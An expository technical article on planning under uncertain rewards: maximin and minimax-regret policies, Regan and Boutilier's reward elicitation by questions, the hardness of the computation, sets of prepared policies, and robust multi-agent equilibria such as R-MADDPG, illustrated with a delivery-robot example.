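Corrected rewards, reward models and robust averages all start from readings of the true reward, so they cannot help when the delivery robot's designer has not decided how much a scratched wall matters. The designer may still be able to set limits, for example that the penalty for a scratch is between 0 and 9. These limits define a set of possible reward functions without assigning them probabilities, and the robot needs a policy that is acceptable under all of them.

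### Worst value and worst regret

Suppose a delivery is worth 10. The short route always scratches the wall, so it earns $10-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for a scratch. The long route avoids the wall but has a delay penalty of 8, so it earns 2.

| Policy | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 9 | Worst value | Regret at c = 0 | Regret at c = 9 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
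| Long route | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The maximin rule chooses the long route because it has the best worst-case value. The long route scores 1 point more than the short route if scratches are expensive, but 8 points less if they are harmless. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, minimise the maximum regret instead, a criterion that selects the short route here.

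They describe a policy by its visit frequencies $f(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's value under a reward function $r$ is then the sum of each frequency times its reward, written $r\cdot f$. For a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, the minimax regret is

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{g}\;\left(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\right)$$

where $g$ is the best policy for $r$. The formula describes a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary answers with the reward function that makes the agent regret it most. The agent may randomise. If the robot takes the short route with probability 8/9, its expected regret is 8/9 at both extremes, slightly better than the 1 it risks by always taking the short route.

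Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin because it counts only losses that another policy would have avoided. At $c=9$ no route earns more than 2, so the short route, which earns 1, has a regret of at most 1. Under maximin, only the value of 1 matters. Maximin is still the better rule when a low value is disastrous in itself, for example if the operator goes bankrupt below 2.

### Asking the user

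The designer can shrink the set by answering questions. Regan and Boutilier use bound questions of the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", with $b$ halfway between the current limits. The robot first asks whether the penalty $c$ for a scratch is at most 4.5. If the answer is yes, the short route earns at least 5.5 and is the best choice for every remaining value of $c$, so the regret is zero even though $c$ could still be anything from 0 to 4.5.

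If the answer is no, the robot asks about 6.75 and then 7.875. A yes to either shows that the short route is optimal. After three noes, the cost is between 7.875 and 9, and the long route's regret is at most 0.125.

When many rewards are unknown, the agent must also choose which one to ask about. A simple rule is to pick the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier prefer to multiply each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, visits the corresponding state and action, because a reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the regret between them.

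They tested both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the agent's questions using a hidden true reward function. With the visit-weighted rule, the agent found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% under the widest-interval rule, which reduced regret more slowly. The agent asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few.

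A larger test involved allocating computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. When the minimax-regret policy guided the questions, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. Questions guided by the maximin policy covered 68%. In the random MDPs, except at the very start, the regret-based questions led to better worst-case values than even the maximin-based ones, because they removed uncertainty where it mattered.

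Unlike a program, people may make mistakes when they answer. A wrong answer can remove the true reward function from the set, and the regret guarantee then no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier also warn that people tend to confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, since a state can seem good only because it leads to other good states. They leave both problems to future work.

### Why the computation is hard

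For a fixed policy, the worst reward function always lies at a corner of the set, but a set defined by 50 separate intervals has $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$ corners. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them all by alternating between two steps. The first step finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions. The second finds the reward function under which this policy has the most regret and adds it to the list. In the delivery example, a list containing only $c=0$ gives the short route. The second step adds $c=9$, and the first then gives the 8/9 mix. The process stops there because no other reward function gives this mix more regret than those already on the list.

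The second problem is the bottleneck because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. The exact method was practical only for small MDPs. A version that lets these variables take fractional values was much faster, and its average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. The paper's method speeds up one step, listing all the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. Each such policy is optimal throughout one region of the set. The delivery example has two regions, which meet at $c=8$. The algorithm starts in one region, calculates its boundaries and crosses each one to find the neighbouring policies. It was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method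 by Regan and Boutilier, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which can be very large.

Ordinary planning avoids such lists by working backwards one step at a time. Maximin planning can do the same, but Regan and Boutilier argue that minimax regret cannot, because an adversary that chose rewards separately at each step would be too powerful. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) still proposes a step-by-step method. The method adds up how much worse each action is than the best one available at that step, and lets the adversary change the model between steps. The paper states that this is exact when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest.

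A small example contradicts them. A robot can stop at a cost of 4, or enter a corridor at no cost and go through one of two doors, each of which independently costs 0 or 10. Entering and taking the second door costs at most 10, so the regret is at most 10. In the step-by-step version, the adversary can set both doors to 10 when the robot enters, which makes entering 6 worse than stopping. It can then change the first door to 0 when the robot takes the second, which adds another 10. The total of 16 is too high because the first door cannot cost both 10 and 0. For dependent uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues make the adversary keep the same model for $n$ steps at a time, which weakens the adversary but takes more computation.

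### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the uncertainty ends just before the agent starts. The designer may set the penalty for a scratch on the morning of the delivery, too late to test a new policy. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They prepare $k$ policies in advance and pick the most suitable one once the true model is known. They choose the $k$ policies to minimise the worst-case regret that remains after the pick. For the delivery robot, two policies are enough for zero regret.

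The KAPS algorithm searches over ways of dividing the possible models into $k$ groups and finds a shared policy for each group. It skips any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. The largest drop in regret always came from adding the second policy, which removed all regret in two of the six types of test problem. With a single policy, KAPS came within 0.01 of the lowest regret found by any method on all 13 test instances. It proved its answer optimal on nine of them within five minutes, whereas an older exact method did so on three.

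Lutz and colleagues prove, using models that differ in their transition probabilities, that the problem is NP-hard even for $k=1$. They consider only deterministic policies, so with one policy the delivery robot would have a maximum regret of 1 instead of 8/9. The list of models must be finite, so a designer who has only intervals would need to choose example models from them.

### From a best policy to an equilibrium

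With several agents, the regret of a policy depends on what the others do. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both play B, an unknown amount between 0.5 and 3 each if both play A, and nothing if their actions differ. If agent 2 plays B, then B is agent 1's best reply under every possible reward function, but if agent 2 plays A, playing B gives agent 1 a regret between 0.5 and 3. The policy that minimises each agent's regret therefore depends on the other agent's policy.

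Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, look for an equilibrium instead. In their robust Markov game, each agent $i$ knows only that its rewards in state $s$ lie in a set $\mathcal R_i(s)$. An imaginary player called "nature" picks the worst rewards in that set for the agent. At a robust Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply to the other agents' policies and to nature:

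$$V_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{R_i\in\mathcal R_i(s)}\;\mathbb E\left[R_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the sets are closed and bounded. The definition uses worst values, so it brings back the caution of maximin. It also doesn't solve the coordination problem. In the example, it is a robust equilibrium for both agents to play A, with a worst value of 0.5, and also for both to play B, with a worst value of 1, because an agent that switches alone gets nothing.

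When there are several agents, each plans for the rewards that are worst for itself, which makes even simple games hard to solve. In an ordinary zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently. But if a payoff could be anything from −1 to 1, each player plans for −1, and the two planned payoffs no longer add up to zero. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that finding a robust equilibrium is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even for zero-sum games with one state, one step and uncertainty only about rewards.

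### Training against nature

Zhang and colleagues first derive a form of Q-learning, but it must solve for an equilibrium at every update, and they can prove convergence only under restrictive conditions. Their practical method, R-MADDPG, adds nature to MADDPG as an extra network for each agent, which outputs a reward for each state and joint action. The critic learns values from that reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to raise the agent's value and nature's network to lower it.

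The tests added noise from a truncated normal distribution to the rewards of simulated particle tasks. The uncertainty level $\lambda$ sets the spread of the noise. In cooperative navigation with three agents and three landmarks, R-MADDPG, MADDPG and M3DDPG (a version of MADDPG designed to handle changes in opponents' behaviour) all succeeded in nearly every episode without noise. At higher values of $\lambda$, up to 8 in this comparison, MADDPG and M3DDPG struggled to learn to cover all the landmarks, while R-MADDPG kept a much higher success rate.

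In predator-prey, three predators chase one prey. The table gives the average number of times per episode that they touched it, over 25 runs.

| Prey | Predators | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.85 | 3.20 |
| R-MADDPG | MADDPG | 2.15 | 1.61 | 2.42 | 2.78 |
| MADDPG | R-MADDPG | 3.40 | 3.82 | 3.19 | 4.64 |
| R-MADDPG | R-MADDPG | 2.66 | 2.37 | 2.69 | 3.58 |

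Robust training helped both sides at every level, but the reported margins of 1.1 to 2.0 touches overlap in every comparison. It also helped when there was no noise to be robust against.

Keep-away, in which an agent tries to occupy a target while an adversary pushes it away, shows the opposite. Against a MADDPG adversary and without noise ($\lambda=0$), the MADDPG agent held the target for 16.8 steps per episode and the robust agent for only 5.1. At $\lambda=3$, the MADDPG agent held it for 1.4 steps and the robust agent for 5.4. The training method is a likelier cause of the robust agent's poor result without noise than caution about the reward. When the set contains only the true reward, there is no worse reward to plan for, so a robust equilibrium should not reduce performance. The robust agent also did twice as well at $\lambda=1$ as at $\lambda=0$.

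A more basic reason to doubt that planning for the worst case explains the gains is that the noise had the same spread for every state and joint action. If the set of rewards nature can choose from matches that noise, the worst reward is always the true reward minus the same constant, which changes no agent's preferences when all episodes have the same length. An exact robust equilibrium would then be an ordinary equilibrium. Nature's network may instead have helped by giving the critic a smooth prediction in place of each noisy reward, as a reward model does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network fits the reward function well in predator-prey without noise, but they did not compare their method with an ordinary reward model. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review called the paper borderline and asked for a more extensive and accurate evaluation.

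*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) tested a robust planning algorithm against a real worst case, in which an adversary chose the model throughout training. The algorithm reached higher values than a non-robust one, although the uncertainty was not limited to rewards.

### Raising the noise in steps

Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning*, built on R-MADDPG by training agents without noise until they succeeded, then raising the noise a little and training again. In cooperative navigation, the agents succeeded at noise levels up to 47, compared with 9 for R-MADDPG alone. In keep-away, the limit rose only from 40 to 43.

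Reward noise affects only training, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, so the policy from the first, noise-free stage would already pass the test. The 47 therefore shows that heavy noise in the later stages did not destroy what the agents had learned, but not that they could have learned it from noisy rewards. An agent with a faulty sensor has no noise-free stage to start from. The approach could still suit agents that train in a simulator with exact rewards and continue learning in the real world.

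### How wide to make the set

All these methods need the set of reward functions in advance. If it leaves out the true one, their guarantees no longer apply. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* warns that an equilibrium learned in a simulator can fail catastrophically for one or all agents when reality differs only slightly from the simulation.

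A set that is too wide can also lower the agents' rewards. In the two-agent example, suppose the designer lowers the limit for both playing A from 0.5 to −0.5 to be safe. If one agent plays A, the other's worst-case reward is now −0.5 for playing A and 0 for playing B, so both playing A is no longer an equilibrium. The agents settle on B and receive 1 each. If the true reward for both playing A is 3, each agent receives 2 less than it would have if both had played A.

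McMahan and colleagues show how the width of the set affects behaviour. Planning for the worst case is equivalent to using the expected rewards and subtracting a penalty that depends on the policy, and the size of the set determines the strength of the penalty. For one common type of set with radius $\alpha$, the penalty is

$$\alpha\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_a\pi(a)^2}$$

which is largest when the agent always takes the same action. Suppose two actions have expected rewards of 1 and 0.8. Up to $\alpha=0.2$, the agent always takes the better one. At $\alpha=1$ it does so only 57% of the time and earns 0.91 on average if the expected rewards were right all along.

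This equivalence also makes some robust games easier to solve. If each player's penalty splits into one part for its own policy and another for its opponent's, as it does for this type of set, a zero-sum game stays zero-sum and efficient algorithms can solve it. A designer may therefore choose a set for its convenient shape, even if it does not match the real uncertainty in the rewards.
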